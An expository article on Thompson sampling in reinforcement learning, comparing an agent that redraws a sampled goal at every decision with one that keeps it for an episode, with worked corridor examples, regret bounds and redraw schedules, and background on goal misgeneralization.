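# Sampling a Goal at Every Decision or Once per Episode: What a Bayesian Posterior over Policies Implies

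## Several possible goals and two ways of acting on them

Thompson sampling is a method for making decisions under uncertainty. The decision maker gives each hypothesis about the world a probability, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and acts as if it were true. William R. Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for clinical trials, where a doctor has to divide patients between two treatments without knowing which works better. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) report in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* that academics largely ignored it until recently, and that companies including Microsoft, Google and Netflix have since used it.

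The same method applies when the uncertainty is about a goal. If the evidence leaves two or more goals possible, an agent can draw one at random and pursue it. This fully specifies what to do for a single decision, but over a sequence of decisions the agent could either draw again before each one or draw once and keep that goal. These two approaches can produce very different behavior from the same probabilities.

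### Policies, episodes, goals and posteriors

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many rounds, it shifts toward actions that bring more reward. The agent learns a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history of observations and actions. A chess program's policy takes the game so far and returns probabilities for the next move. Some policies put all the probability on one action. In simple problems, a policy may need only the current position and the time left.

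An *episode* is a stretch of consecutive decisions, after which the situation resets. One game of chess is an episode, and so is one level of a video game.

Researchers usually write a goal down as a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen. A *goal hypothesis* is one candidate for what the agent pursues, together with the policy that pursues it. Bayesian statistics attaches a probability to each candidate *g*. It starts from a prior probability p(g), multiplies it by the probability p(D | g) that this goal would have produced the data D, and rescales so that the results add up to 1:

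p(g | D) = p(D | g) p(g) / Σ p(D | g′) p(g′), where the sum runs over all candidates g′.

The probabilities p(g | D) are the *posterior*. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir used a posterior to infer what an expert wants from what the expert does. They assumed that the probability of the expert choosing an action grows exponentially with the action's long-run value under the expert's own reward function. Even in their opening example, a toy world of four states, at least three quite different reward functions explain the expert's behavior, which is why a distribution is needed rather than a single answer.

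### Why training can leave the goal open

Trained agents raise the same difficulty. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earns a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no reward for anything else. In every training level the coin sat at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and got the same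 result.

"Get the coin" and "run to the right" call for the same moves in every training level, so the training data are equally probable under both goals. The likelihoods therefore cancel in Bayes' rule, and the odds between the goals are the same after a million levels as they were before the first. Only a level with the coin somewhere else can change those odds.

A third candidate goal was "go to the wall". Langosco and colleagues tested it by making the end wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through all 114 times it got there. That favors "run to the right". But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, so one training run had produced two different proxies for the coin in the same agent.

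Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the example into a definition. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if, in every training situation, exactly the same policies are optimal for both. They prove that if a training method may output any agent that performs optimally in such an environment, and the two goals diverge badly elsewhere, then it may output an agent that pursues the wrong one. One could object to the premise that the method may output any optimal agent, because real training methods are more likely to produce some of these agents than others.

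Several goals can survive training even when some of the training data distinguishes them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) considers a mouse in mazes where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. If training stops at any policy within a small margin of the best possible score, and few enough mazes distinguish "go to the cheese" from "go to the corner", it can stop at a mouse that always heads for the corner. A strict Bayesian who knew that only cheese is rewarded would drop the corner hypothesis after a few of those distinguishing mazes. Trained networks can be slower. When Langosco and colleagues scattered the cheese over a region around a corner, their agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, however, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.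 A posterior over goals is therefore an idealization of how training treats the candidates, and its accuracy probably varies between environments.

It is also unclear what probabilities to assign to the surviving candidates. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines a model by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár in which an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to optimal performance in training. Experiments suggest that the probabilities are unequal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favoring color over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents and found that shape tended to matter more than color.

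Chance also affects which goal an agent learns. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line and changed only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. When given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem. Yellow on a screen is red plus green, so the agents that preferred the line had probably learned to find their target through the green channel.

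That spread is a distribution over training runs, though. Each agent in it might have one fixed preference, in which case only an outsider who doesn't know the seed is uncertain about the goal. How often to draw a goal matters only when the randomness is inside a single agent. Brown and Young's measurements come a little closer to this case, since they ran each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects and recorded how often it reached each object first. The preferences were fairly coherent, in that a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores. But counting arrivals can't show whether a 70–30 split between two objects comes from the layout of the mazes, from an agent that settles on one object at the start of each run, or from one that wavers along the way.

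### A corridor with two ends

Russo and colleagues compare the two ways of drawing in a much simpler world, a corridor of positions numbered from −N to N. Suppose the agent starts at 0 and moves one position left or right at each step, and the episode ends after N steps. In their version, the agent knows how the corridor works but not which end gives the reward, and both ends are equally likely. In terms of goals, the posterior gives probability 1/2 to each of two hypotheses: "reach the left end", whose policy always steps left, and "reach the right end", whose policy always steps right. Since each end is N steps away, the agent reaches one only if every step goes in the same direction.

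The first way of acting is *fixed-weight resampling*. The agent draws a goal again at every decision, with weights that do not depend on its earlier actions in the episode.

1. Draw a goal from the posterior.
2. Take one action from that goal's policy.
3. Discard the goal. If steps remain, return to 1 with the same weights as before.

The alternative is *per-episode sampling*, in which the agent draws one goal at the start and follows its policy to the end.

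1. Draw a goal from the posterior.
2. Follow that goal's policy until the episode ends.
3. Update the posterior on whatever the episode revealed, and return to 1 for the next episode.

In reinforcement learning, Thompson sampling usually samples once per episode. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Russo and Van Roy, 2013) calls its version posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) and credits the idea to earlier work by Malcolm Strens. For each episode, the agent draws a complete model of the environment, including its rewards, computes the policy that would be optimal if that model were true, and follows that policy until the episode ends. The paper also proves a limit on how much reward the agent can expect to lose by learning this way.

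Here is one run of each rule with N = 10, where L is a step left and R a step right.

| Rule | Actions | Positions after each step |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-weight resampling | R L L R R R L R L R | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 |
| Per-episode sampling | L L L L L L L L L L | −1, −2, −3, −4, −5, −6, −7, −8, −9, −10 |

Fixed-weight resampling makes all 1,024 possible sequences of ten steps equally likely, and most of them, like the first sequence, wander near the middle. Per-episode sampling can produce only two sequences, ten lefts or ten rights, each with probability 1/2. The rules differ only in how the steps within an episode depend on each other. At any single step, the chance of going right is 1/2 under both rules, so someone who saw only the seventh step of many episodes could not tell which rule the agent was using.

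Averaging over goals differs from drawing one, however often the agent draws. An averaging agent weights the value of each course of action under each goal by the posterior, then takes the course with the highest average. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the optimal policy for the average reward function has the smallest expected loss. Suppose that the two goals are equally probable, that each end of the corridor is worth 1 under its own goal and 0 under the other, and that a door at the start is worth 0.6 under both. The averaging agent always takes the door, because each end averages only 0.5, while an agent that draws a goal never does, because one of the ends is worth 1 under whichever goal it draws.

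Sampling a goal is often a mistake for an agent with nothing left to learn. The usual argument for it is that it makes an agent explore. Russo and colleagues describe three slot machines. The first two have been played a thousand times each and pay out about 60% and 40% of the time. The third has been played only five times, and the best guess for it is 40%. An agent that always picks the machine with the highest estimated average will probably play the first one forever. Thompson sampling picks each machine with the probability that it is really the best, which is about 0.82, 0 and 0.18 respectively, so the third machine gets a proper trial.

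One play of a slot machine doesn't undo another, so an agent can draw before every play. In the corridor, however, a step left cancels a step right. The agent acted on the same posterior, 1/2 and 1/2, in both runs in the table, but it reached an end in one and finished two steps from where it began in the other. The instruction to "act on the posterior" therefore doesn't specify how often the agent should draw.

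## Drawing a new goal at every decision

An agent that redraws its goal before every decision can change direction at any moment, but each of its choices follows a simple formula. Write w(g) for the posterior probability of goal g, π_g for that goal's policy, and h for everything the agent has observed and done so far in the episode. Under fixed-weight resampling, the probability of action a is

P(a | h) = Σ w(g) π_g(a | h), where the sum runs over all goals g.

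The history h appears in the policies but not in the weights. Each goal's policy can respond to where the agent is, but the weights don't depend on how it got there, so an agent that has stepped left nine times in a row is as likely to draw "reach the right end" as it was at the start. Evidence about the world can still change the weights, for example when the agent reaches an end and finds the reward there, but the agent's own choices can't. Because the draws are independent, the probability of a sequence of actions is a product of these sums, one for each decision.

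Ortega and Braun proposed a version of Thompson sampling, the Bayesian control rule, that draws a new sample at every time step. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, traces Thompson sampling for general environments to them.

### The corridor as a random walk

In the corridor, the formula gives each direction a probability of 1/2 wherever the agent stands, so the agent follows a symmetric random walk. Its typical distance from the start grows only with the square root of the number of steps. After ten steps, the agent is back at its starting point 25% of the time and within two positions of it 66% of the time.

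To reach the right end in N steps, the agent has to draw "right" N times in a row, which has probability 2^(−N). Reaching the left end has the same probability, so the chance of reaching either end is 2 × 2^(−N), or 2^(1−N). For N = 10, that is 1 in 512.

Redrawing therefore lowers each goal's chance of success from 1/2 to 1/1,024, so a single draw is better for either goal. A single draw is also better when the weights are unequal, because a goal with weight w succeeds with probability w under a single draw and w^N under redrawing, and w^N is always smaller. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and ten steps, the likelier goal's chance of success drops from 90% to 35%, and the other's drops from 10% to one in ten billion.

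The deadline causes much of this damage. Suppose instead that the episode continues until the agent reaches either end. From position x, a coin-flip step leads to x + 1 or x − 1, and the average of (x + 1)² and (x − 1)² is x² + 1, so each step adds 1 to the expected squared distance from the start. The squared distance at either end is N², so the walk takes N² steps on average. With N = 10, that is 100 steps, compared with 10 for an agent that keeps one goal. The agent is still equally likely to reach either end, so without the deadline, redrawing the goal only slows it down.

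Without a deadline, redrawing can work better than a single draw for one of the goals if the weights are unequal. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the agent drifts steadily to the right and arrives in about 12.5 steps on average. It reaches the left end first, achieving the less likely goal, about once in 3.5 billion episodes. It therefore achieves the likelier goal almost every time, compared with 90% of the time under a single draw.

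### Simulations of redrawing

Russo and colleagues simulated both rules in the corridor, using two priors. The first prior is informative. It matches the true setup, so the agent knows everything except which end has the reward. If the agent draws once per episode, it learns this in a single episode, since reaching either end shows where the reward is. If it redraws at every step, it moves at random until it happens to reach an end, and Russo and colleagues say it needs "a minimum of" 2^N episodes before the first expected reward.

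Direct calculation gives a smaller average wait than 2^N episodes. In an episode of N steps, the agent reaches one of the ends with probability 2^(1−N), so its first arrival takes 2^(N−1) episodes on average, or 512 when N = 10. Half of these arrivals are at the rewarded end. After the other half, the agent knows where the reward is and walks straight to it in the next episode, so the first reward comes after about 512.5 episodes on average. The figure of 2^N, or 1,024, is the average for an agent that must reach the rewarded end by luck and learns nothing from reaching the other end. Neither number is a minimum, because the agent could reach an end in its first episode, and the probability that it has reached one passes one half at around episode 355. The direct calculation roughly halves the average wait, which still doubles each time the corridor grows by one position on each side.

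Episode length matters much more. If each episode lasted 100 steps instead of 10, an agent that redraws its goal at every decision would reach an end of the same corridor in about 63% of episodes.

Under the second, uninformative prior, the agent does not know at first where its moves lead, and it gives the reward for every action in every position a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Redrawing does better here than under the informative prior, but still worse than one draw per episode, and the gap again widens as the corridor gets longer. Redrawing probably does better because the agent now learns something from every step. When it finds no reward in a position, that position becomes less attractive in later draws, which pushes the agent toward places it has not visited. Under the informative prior, the agent already knows that the middle of the corridor is empty, so it learns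 nothing by crossing it. An agent that gets no evidence about its goals during an episode is closer to the informative case.

The same problem appears with neural networks. In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) trained networks with several output branches, called heads, each of which separately estimates how much reward an action will bring. The heads start from different random weights, and their disagreement serves as a rough posterior. One version of the agent picks a head at random and follows it for a whole episode. Another, called Thompson DQN, picks a new head at every step and is otherwise identical, so the comparison isolates how often the agent draws. The task was a chain of N positions in which the agent starts near the left and has to reach the far right, with N + 9 steps per episode and 2,000 episodes of training. As the chain grew,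 only the version that kept one head for the whole episode continued to learn well. For any agent that explores without a sustained plan, the paper gives a lower bound of 99 + 2^(N−11) episodes on the expected learning time, which exceeds the 2,000 available episodes once N reaches 22.

*Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (Dimakopoulou and Van Roy, 2018) tests redrawing on teams of agents that share what they learn. One test problem is a corridor of 100 positions with the start in the middle. One end gives a reward of 100 and the other a reward of −100, with each end equally likely to be the good one, and most steps in between give −1. Each agent has 150 steps, about three times as many as it needs, and the whole team learns which end is good as soon as one agent reaches either end. The redrawing agents spent their steps on "meaningless oscillations", and enlarging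 the team did not reduce the average loss per agent. This is because a random walk would need about 2,450 steps on average to reach an end, and the chance that a given agent gets there within 150 is roughly 1 in 10,000.

Their agents also looked for the most rewarding ten-step path through a random network of 100 points. In this task, redrawing led to 191% more regret (reward lost compared with the best possible policy) than seed sampling. In seed sampling, each agent keeps one set of random numbers for the whole episode but continues to update its model with the team's data.

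That second ability matters a lot in a team. *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a test on cartpole, a standard control task with a pole hinged to a moving cart. As the number of agents grew, those using seed sampling soon reached a high reward, while those that redrew their goal at every decision improved far more slowly or not at all. Agents that kept one goal for each episode but ignored their teammates' discoveries until it ended also did badly.

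Most of these tasks were bound to make redrawing look bad. Osband and colleagues call their chains toy problems, and in a corridor with nothing in the middle, every reversal sets the agent back. The simulations show how much redrawing can hurt performance when a goal takes a long unbroken run of actions, but not how common such goals are.

### Erratic sequences and costly ones

It is natural to call the redrawing agent's path through the corridor erratic. To make the word exact, compare the sequence of actions with each goal separately. The probability of a sequence under goal g is the product of the probabilities that π_g gives to its actions, one after another. *A sequence is erratic if its probability is zero or tiny under every single goal.*

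"Tiny" needs a standard of comparison, because a long sequence can be improbable without being erratic. A policy that flips a coin over some unimportant detail at each of 50 steps gives every possible sequence a tiny probability. A better measure is how often a goal's own policy would produce a sequence at least as improbable as the one observed. The sequence is erratic if this frequency is below some cutoff, say 1%, for every goal.

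The ten redrawn steps in the earlier table had six moves right and four left. If the policies never make mistakes, this sequence has probability zero under both goals. If each policy steps the wrong way 5% of the time, the four left moves are mistakes for the policy that aims for the right end, and it makes four or more mistakes in about 0.1% of ten-step episodes. The six right moves are mistakes for the policy that aims for the left end, and it makes six or more in about three episodes in a million.

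With perfect policies, all but two of the 1,024 possible sequences are erratic, so an agent that redraws its goal produces an erratic sequence in 99.8% of its episodes. An agent that follows a single goal throughout will fall below the 1% cutoff for that goal less than 1% of the time, whatever the goals are. Erratic behavior is therefore fairly good evidence that the agent isn't following a single goal, as long as the list of goals is complete. If the list omits the agent's real goal, an observer could easily mistake purposeful behavior for erratic behavior.

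An agent that redraws its goal at every decision can behave erratically without getting a worse result. Suppose an agent is walking through a street grid to the far north-east corner. Under one goal hypothesis, the goal is to get there by way of the north side, and the policy goes all the way north and then east. Under the other, the goal is to get there by way of the east side, and the policy goes all the way east and then north. An agent that redraws its goal at every junction will zigzag, and its route will usually have zero probability under both policies. But the zigzag is as long as either of the other routes and ends at the same corner, so the agent loses nothing if only arrival matters.

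An agent can also act consistently and still miss the reward. If the reward is on the right, an agent that draws the goal "reach the left end" once and walks ten steps left receives no reward.

### Where redrawing does no harm

The two rules are identical when an episode has only one decision. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) give an example in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either always 2 or always −2, and the agent assigns each possibility a probability of 1/2. The remaining actions give slightly less than 1. In each one-step episode, the agent draws one of the two possibilities and acts as if it were true. If it draws 2, it takes action 2 and learns which possibility is true. If it draws −2, it takes action 1, learns nothing and draws again in the next episode.

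If action 2 is good, the agent loses 1 each time it takes action 1 instead, which happens once on average before it tries action 2. If action 2 is bad, the agent tries it once and loses 3, the difference between 1 and −2. The average total loss is 2. The method works here because the agent draws again. An agent that drew once and kept the result through all later episodes would have an even chance of never trying action 2, and if action 2 was good, that agent would keep losing 1 every time.

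Redrawing also does little harm when one goal has nearly all of the posterior weight. If the other goals together have weight ε, the probability that an agent draws none of them in T decisions is (1 − ε)^T. With ε = 0.001, that is 99% over ten decisions but only 37% over a thousand. How concentrated the posterior must be therefore depends on the length of the episode and on whether the agent can undo a stray action. In the corridor, a wrong step delays an agent with time to spare by two steps, but an agent with exactly N steps available can no longer reach the goal.

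When all the goals recommend the same action, it doesn't matter which one the agent draws. In the CoinRun training levels, an agent could switch between "get the coin" and "run to the right" at every step, and an observer could not tell until the coin was moved. The goals may only need to agree at the decisions that matter. When Osband and colleagues compared the heads of their bootstrapped networks on Atari games, the heads agreed at clearly crucial moments and differed at less important ones. But those heads had all trained on the same score, so their agreement is weak evidence about goals that conflict.

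Sometimes the environment keeps an agent committed to its first choice. In another of their test problems, Dimakopoulou and Van Roy let each agent choose one of ten chains, each with an unknown reward at its end, and did not let it switch afterward. An agent that redraws its goal may come to favor a different chain after its first move, but it must stay on the one it chose. Redrawing performed as well as seed sampling in this problem.

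### Where redrawing does better

In the corridor, a goal fails unless every action serves it, but some goals need only one action that does. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons in each of ten rounds. One goal is to press the left button at least once, and the other is to press the right button at least once. Each goal has weight 1/2, and its policy presses that goal's button in every round.

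An agent that keeps one draw always satisfies the goal it drew and never the other, so it satisfies each goal half the time. An agent that redraws at every decision fails a given goal only if it draws the other one ten times in a row, so it satisfies each goal with probability 1 − 2^(−10), or 99.9%, and both goals 99.8% of the time. Its sequences are as erratic as the ones in the corridor, but they satisfy each goal far more often than a single draw does.

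The button game and the corridor are two extremes of the same calculation. If a goal needs at least k matching actions out of ten, a redrawing agent achieves it whenever ten coin flips produce k or more heads:

| Matching actions needed | Success when redrawing | Success when keeping one goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 3 | 94.5% | 50% |
| 5 | 62.3% | 50% |
| 6 | 37.7% | 50% |
| 8 | 5.5% | 50% |
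| 10 | 0.1% | 50% |

With equal weights, redrawing is better for goals that need up to half of the actions and worse for goals that need more. If each matching action is worth one point, the two rules have the same average score. A redrawing agent scores about five points for each goal, and an agent that keeps one goal scores ten for that goal and zero for the other, which is also five on average. Each action, taken alone, has the same probability under both rules, so their average values can differ only when the value of one action depends on the others.

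The advantage of redrawing in the button game also depends on the policies. "Press left at least once" doesn't require pressing left ten times. Suppose each goal's policy pressed its own button in the first round and chose a button by coin flip in the other nine. An agent that drew one goal and kept it would be certain to satisfy that goal and would satisfy the other with probability 511/512. On average, each goal would succeed 1,023 times in 1,024, the same rate as redrawing with the original policies. In this example, redrawing compensated for policies that used more rounds than their goals needed.

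## Keeping one sampled goal, and for how long

An agent that keeps its sampled goal also needs a rule for when to draw another. This question did not arise in Thompson's clinical trials, because each draw guided the treatment of a single patient.

In 1998, Richard Dearden and colleagues applied the idea to sequences with an algorithm that draws again at every step. Malcolm Strens's 2000 method, the forerunner of PSRL, keeps each draw for longer. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) reports that Strens proposed keeping it for either one episode or roughly the number of steps the agent is likely to need to plan ahead. The method remained mainly a heuristic until Osband and colleagues analyzed it as PSRL in 2013.

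PSRL treats the environment as a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The agent knows the states and actions but not these probabilities, so it starts with a prior over possible models. At the start of each episode, it samples one model and follows the best policy for that model for all τ steps. Evidence it gathers during the episode affects only the next draw, even if that evidence shows the model is false.

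### How the regret bound works

The proof rests on a simple fact about the draw. Suppose the true model M* really does come from the prior. Given the data so far, M* then has the posterior distribution. The sampled model M also has the posterior distribution, because the agent drew it from there. The two models may be very different, but any quantity g that can be calculated from a model has the same expected value for both:

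E[g(M*) | data] = E[g(M) | data].

Regret is hard to analyze because it compares the agent's reward with that of the best possible policy, which the agent doesn't know. By the lemma, the best possible reward in M* equals the best possible reward in M on average, so the second can replace the first in the expected regret. Since the agent follows the best policy for M, its expected regret is the average amount by which that policy's reward in M exceeds its reward in M*.

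The earlier example with an action worth either 2 or −2 shows the substitution at work. The agent can take a safe action worth 1 instead, and both possibilities have probability 1/2. The true value and the drawn value are independent, which gives four equally likely cases:

| True value | Drawn value | Reward the draw predicts | Reward received | Overestimate | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
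| 2 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 4 | 3 |
| −2 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns differ case by case, but both average 1.

An overestimate can't persist, because the agent keeps testing the policy whose value is overestimated. After n tries of an action in a state, the error in the agent's estimate of where the action leads is about √(S/n), where S is the number of states. Over T steps spread across all combinations of the S states and A actions, these errors add up to about S√(AT). A single error can affect the reward for the rest of the episode, so the proof multiplies the total by τ. The 2013 bound on expected regret is therefore τS√(AT), ignoring constants and logarithms. This bound grows with the square root of T, so the bound on the average loss per step shrinks toward zero.

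In *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, Osband and Van Roy (2017) lowered the bound to τ√(SAT), a tenfold improvement with 100 states. However, the proof assumes that the agent's beliefs about different states and actions are independent. They are not independent in the corridor, where finding nothing at the left end shows that the reward is at the right end.

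Goo and Hong (2026) removed the assumption in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, proving that unmodified PSRL achieves a rate of τ√(SAT) under any prior, including those with correlated parts. No algorithm can guarantee a better rate if the environment's rules can change between steps of an episode. When the rules stay the same, the theoretical minimum is lower by a factor of √τ, and their bound does not reach it.

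These bounds describe how losses grow, but they are poor predictions for a particular task. The most any agent could lose is one unit of reward per step. For a corridor of 21 positions and ten-step episodes, the 2013 bound, with its constants included, stays above that level for about 57 million steps. An agent that knows the layout and draws a goal once per episode loses half a reward in total on average, because it goes to the wrong end at most once.

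The bounds are also averages over the prior. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that PSRL may still learn slowly in some hard environments. The 2013 paper partly addresses this by proving that the loss per step also tends to zero in any environment with positive prior probability.

PSRL did well in simulation. In RiverSwim, a standard test, an agent swims along a chain of six positions. The left end gives a small reward, and the right end gives a much larger one, but the agent must swim against the current to reach it. Over 10,000 steps, Osband and colleagues recorded a regret of about 69 for PSRL and 1,260 for UCRL2, an algorithm that acts on the most optimistic model consistent with its data.

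Sampling can still be a wasteful way to explore. Leike and colleagues describe a set of slot machines in which the first always pays slightly less than 1, one of the others always pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. If the first machine pays 0.99 and there are 100 others, an agent that stays with the first machine earns 1 less over 100 plays than it would have earned on the best machine. Thompson sampling tries about half of the others before it finds the best one, so it earns about 50 less.

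### Why some information needs a sustained plan

The substitution in the proof works because the agent follows one model's best policy for a whole episode. An agent that redraws the model at every step combines actions from different models' best policies, and the resulting policy may not be the best one for any model. In practice, this is a disadvantage when useful information is several steps away.

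In *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) use the term *deep exploration* for exploration that considers what an action will make it possible to learn later. A deep explorer may take several steps that bring neither reward nor information to reach a state that offers either. They contrast deep exploration with dithering, in which the agent occasionally replaces its preferred action with a random one, and with myopic exploration, in which the agent tries an unpromising action only if that action is itself informative. With either of these alternatives, learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states.

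"Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN" by Osband and colleagues illustrates the difference with a chain of seven positions. The agent starts in the middle and has three steps. The left end gives a known small reward, and the reward at the right end is unknown. Suppose the agent assigns the right end a 10% chance of a large reward and a 90% chance of a penalty, and walks left whenever it draws the penalty. If it keeps each draw for the whole episode, it reaches the right end in one episode out of 10 until it learns the reward there. If it redraws at every step, it must draw the large reward three times in a row to get there, which happens in one episode out of 1,000. A myopic explorer never heads right, because the first step in that direction reveals nothing.

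How much the resampling schedule matters depends on where the agent can gather evidence. In *Scalar Posterior Sampling with Applications*, Theocharous, Wen and colleagues tested agents in a RiverSwim chain of 50 positions with two candidate models of the current. When the models disagreed about the current everywhere, each attempt to swim was informative, and agents learned quickly under every schedule tested. In a second version, the models agreed about the current near the start, but the best direction to swim there was opposite under the two models. An agent that sampled a new model at every step swam back and forth in this stretch, where it could learn nothing, and earned much less reward.

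### When nothing resets

Many tasks have no natural episodes. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, suggest that a designer can often impose artificial ones, such as one day of production at a power plant. But if a fixed length is too short for the best policy to yield its reward, the agent may never learn that policy. If it is much longer than that, the agent wastes time on plans that its data already contradict. And if the agent loses reward each time it changes plans, changing them at fixed intervals keeps its average loss from ever reaching zero.

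Leike and colleagues follow Strens's suggestion and base the holding time on how far ahead the agent values rewards. Their agent discounts future rewards and keeps each draw for one *effective horizon*, the number of steps after which only a fraction ε of the total discounted weight remains. If each step's reward counts 1% less than the previous step's and ε is 1%, the horizon is 459 steps. The agent lowers ε over time, so it holds later draws for longer. They prove that its expected shortfall from the best policy tends to zero in any countable class of environments that contains the true one. If the agent can also recover from its mistakes and the horizon doesn't grow too fast, the average regret per step tends to zero as well.

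Other designers base the timing on the data, commonly redrawing when the number of times the agent has taken some action in some state has doubled. This works for optimistic algorithms like UCRL2. Lazy PSRL used a similar rule, redrawing its model once the data had sufficiently reduced its uncertainty. In 2016, Osband and Van Roy found an error in the proof of its regret bound. The lemma used in the proof guarantees that the true and sampled models have the same reward per step on average. It doesn't guarantee the same for reward per step multiplied by episode length, because that length can depend on which model is true.

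Their counterexample is an environment with one state and one action that gives a reward of either 1 at every step or 0 at every step, with equal probability. The agent redraws as soon as it receives a reward, or after 1,000 steps without one. If it draws 0 and the true reward is 1, the first reward corrects the error after one step. If it draws 1 and the true reward is 0, the error lasts for all 1,000 steps. Each mismatch has probability 1/4, so over 1,000 steps the total reward under the sampled models exceeds the true total by 249.75 on average. The proof had assumed that this average difference was zero. The bound may still be true, and Osband and Van Roy suggest treating it as a conjecture.

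Holding times that depend on the draw have a similar effect on goals. Suppose an agent draws again whenever it completes its current goal, and two equally likely goals take 10 and 90 steps. It draws both goals equally often but spends 90% of its steps on the longer one. The share of steps an agent spends on each goal generally matches the posterior only if the holding time doesn't depend on the goal.

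Ouyang, Nayyar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes*, repaired the argument with an algorithm called TSDE (Thompson sampling with dynamic episodes). It redraws when either of two conditions is met:

- the current episode has become one step longer than the previous one, or
- the number of times the agent has taken some action in some state has more than doubled since the episode began.

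The first condition limits each episode to a length that the agent knows when it makes the draw. The proof can therefore replace the unpredictable length with a predictable one, which adds at most one step per episode. The proof also uses a version of the lemma that holds when redraw times depend on past data. Episodes can lengthen only gradually.

Counting visits is impractical when an agent may never see the same state twice. Theocharous and colleagues avoid it with DS-PSRL, which redraws its model on a fixed schedule, at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* (Xu, Dong and Van Roy, 2022) introduces Continuing PSRL, which redraws at random. At each step, it draws a new model with probability 1 − γ and otherwise keeps the current one, so a draw lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. When planning, the agent weights each step γ times as much as the one before,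 which suits a plan that has probability γ of being kept at each step.

With a fixed γ, the loss per step doesn't fall to zero, so the agent has to redraw less often as it gains experience. If the designer knows the total number of steps T in advance, setting 1 − γ = √(SA/T) gives the same form of regret bound as TSDE. In the table below, h measures how much the agent's starting state can affect its total reward in the long run. The last column applies each rule to the six-position river with two actions.

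| Method | When the agent redraws | Guarantee | Draws in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | After most of the discounted weight has passed | Expected shortfall tends to zero | About 22, with 1% discounting and ε fixed at 1% |
| TSDE | When either condition is met | Regret of about hS√(AT) | At most 1,486 |
| DS-PSRL | When the elapsed time has doubled | Regret of about √T, if the posterior narrows quickly enough | 14 |
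| Continuing PSRL | At random | Regret of about hS√(AT) | About 347 on average |

### What early and late redraws cost

Under random redrawing, changing the redraw probability moves the agent gradually between two extremes. At a probability of 1, the agent follows fixed-weight resampling until it finds new evidence, and at 0 it keeps its first draw forever.

Suppose the corridor with ends ten steps from the start never resets, and the reward is equally likely to be at either end. The agent updates its posterior when it reaches an end but changes its plan only at the next redraw. If it reaches the wrong end first, it stays there until it redraws, then walks to the other end. For a redraw probability p, the agent takes an average of 10 + 90p/(2 − p) steps to reach its first end. Half the time, that is the wrong end, and the agent then waits (1 − p)/p steps on average and walks another 20.

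| Redraw probability | Average steps to reach either end | Average steps to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 50.5 |
| 0.1 | 14.7 | 29.2 |
| 0.01 | 10.5 | 70 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 519.5 |

An agent that redraws too often wanders, while one that redraws too rarely keeps following a plan already shown to be wrong. The best value of p is almost exactly 0.1, so each draw is held for ten steps on average, which is also the distance to either end of the corridor. In longer corridors, the best holding time stays close to the distance from the start to either end. This supports Strens's idea of matching the holding time to the planning distance, at least when both goals are equally far away.

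Leike and colleagues give an example in which an agent never stops losing reward by holding its draws. The agent can get a reward of 1/2 at every step, or it can take a two-step detour that gives no reward unless a better path has opened. The path never opens in the true environment, but the agent can't rule out that it will open later, so it takes the detour from time to time to check. After the first step of each detour, the best action is to turn back, but the agent is committed to its draw and takes the second step too. The detours become rarer, which is why the expected shortfall still tends to zero, but they never stop. Leike and colleagues expect that redrawing at every step could avoid this problem, under strong assumptions about discounting.

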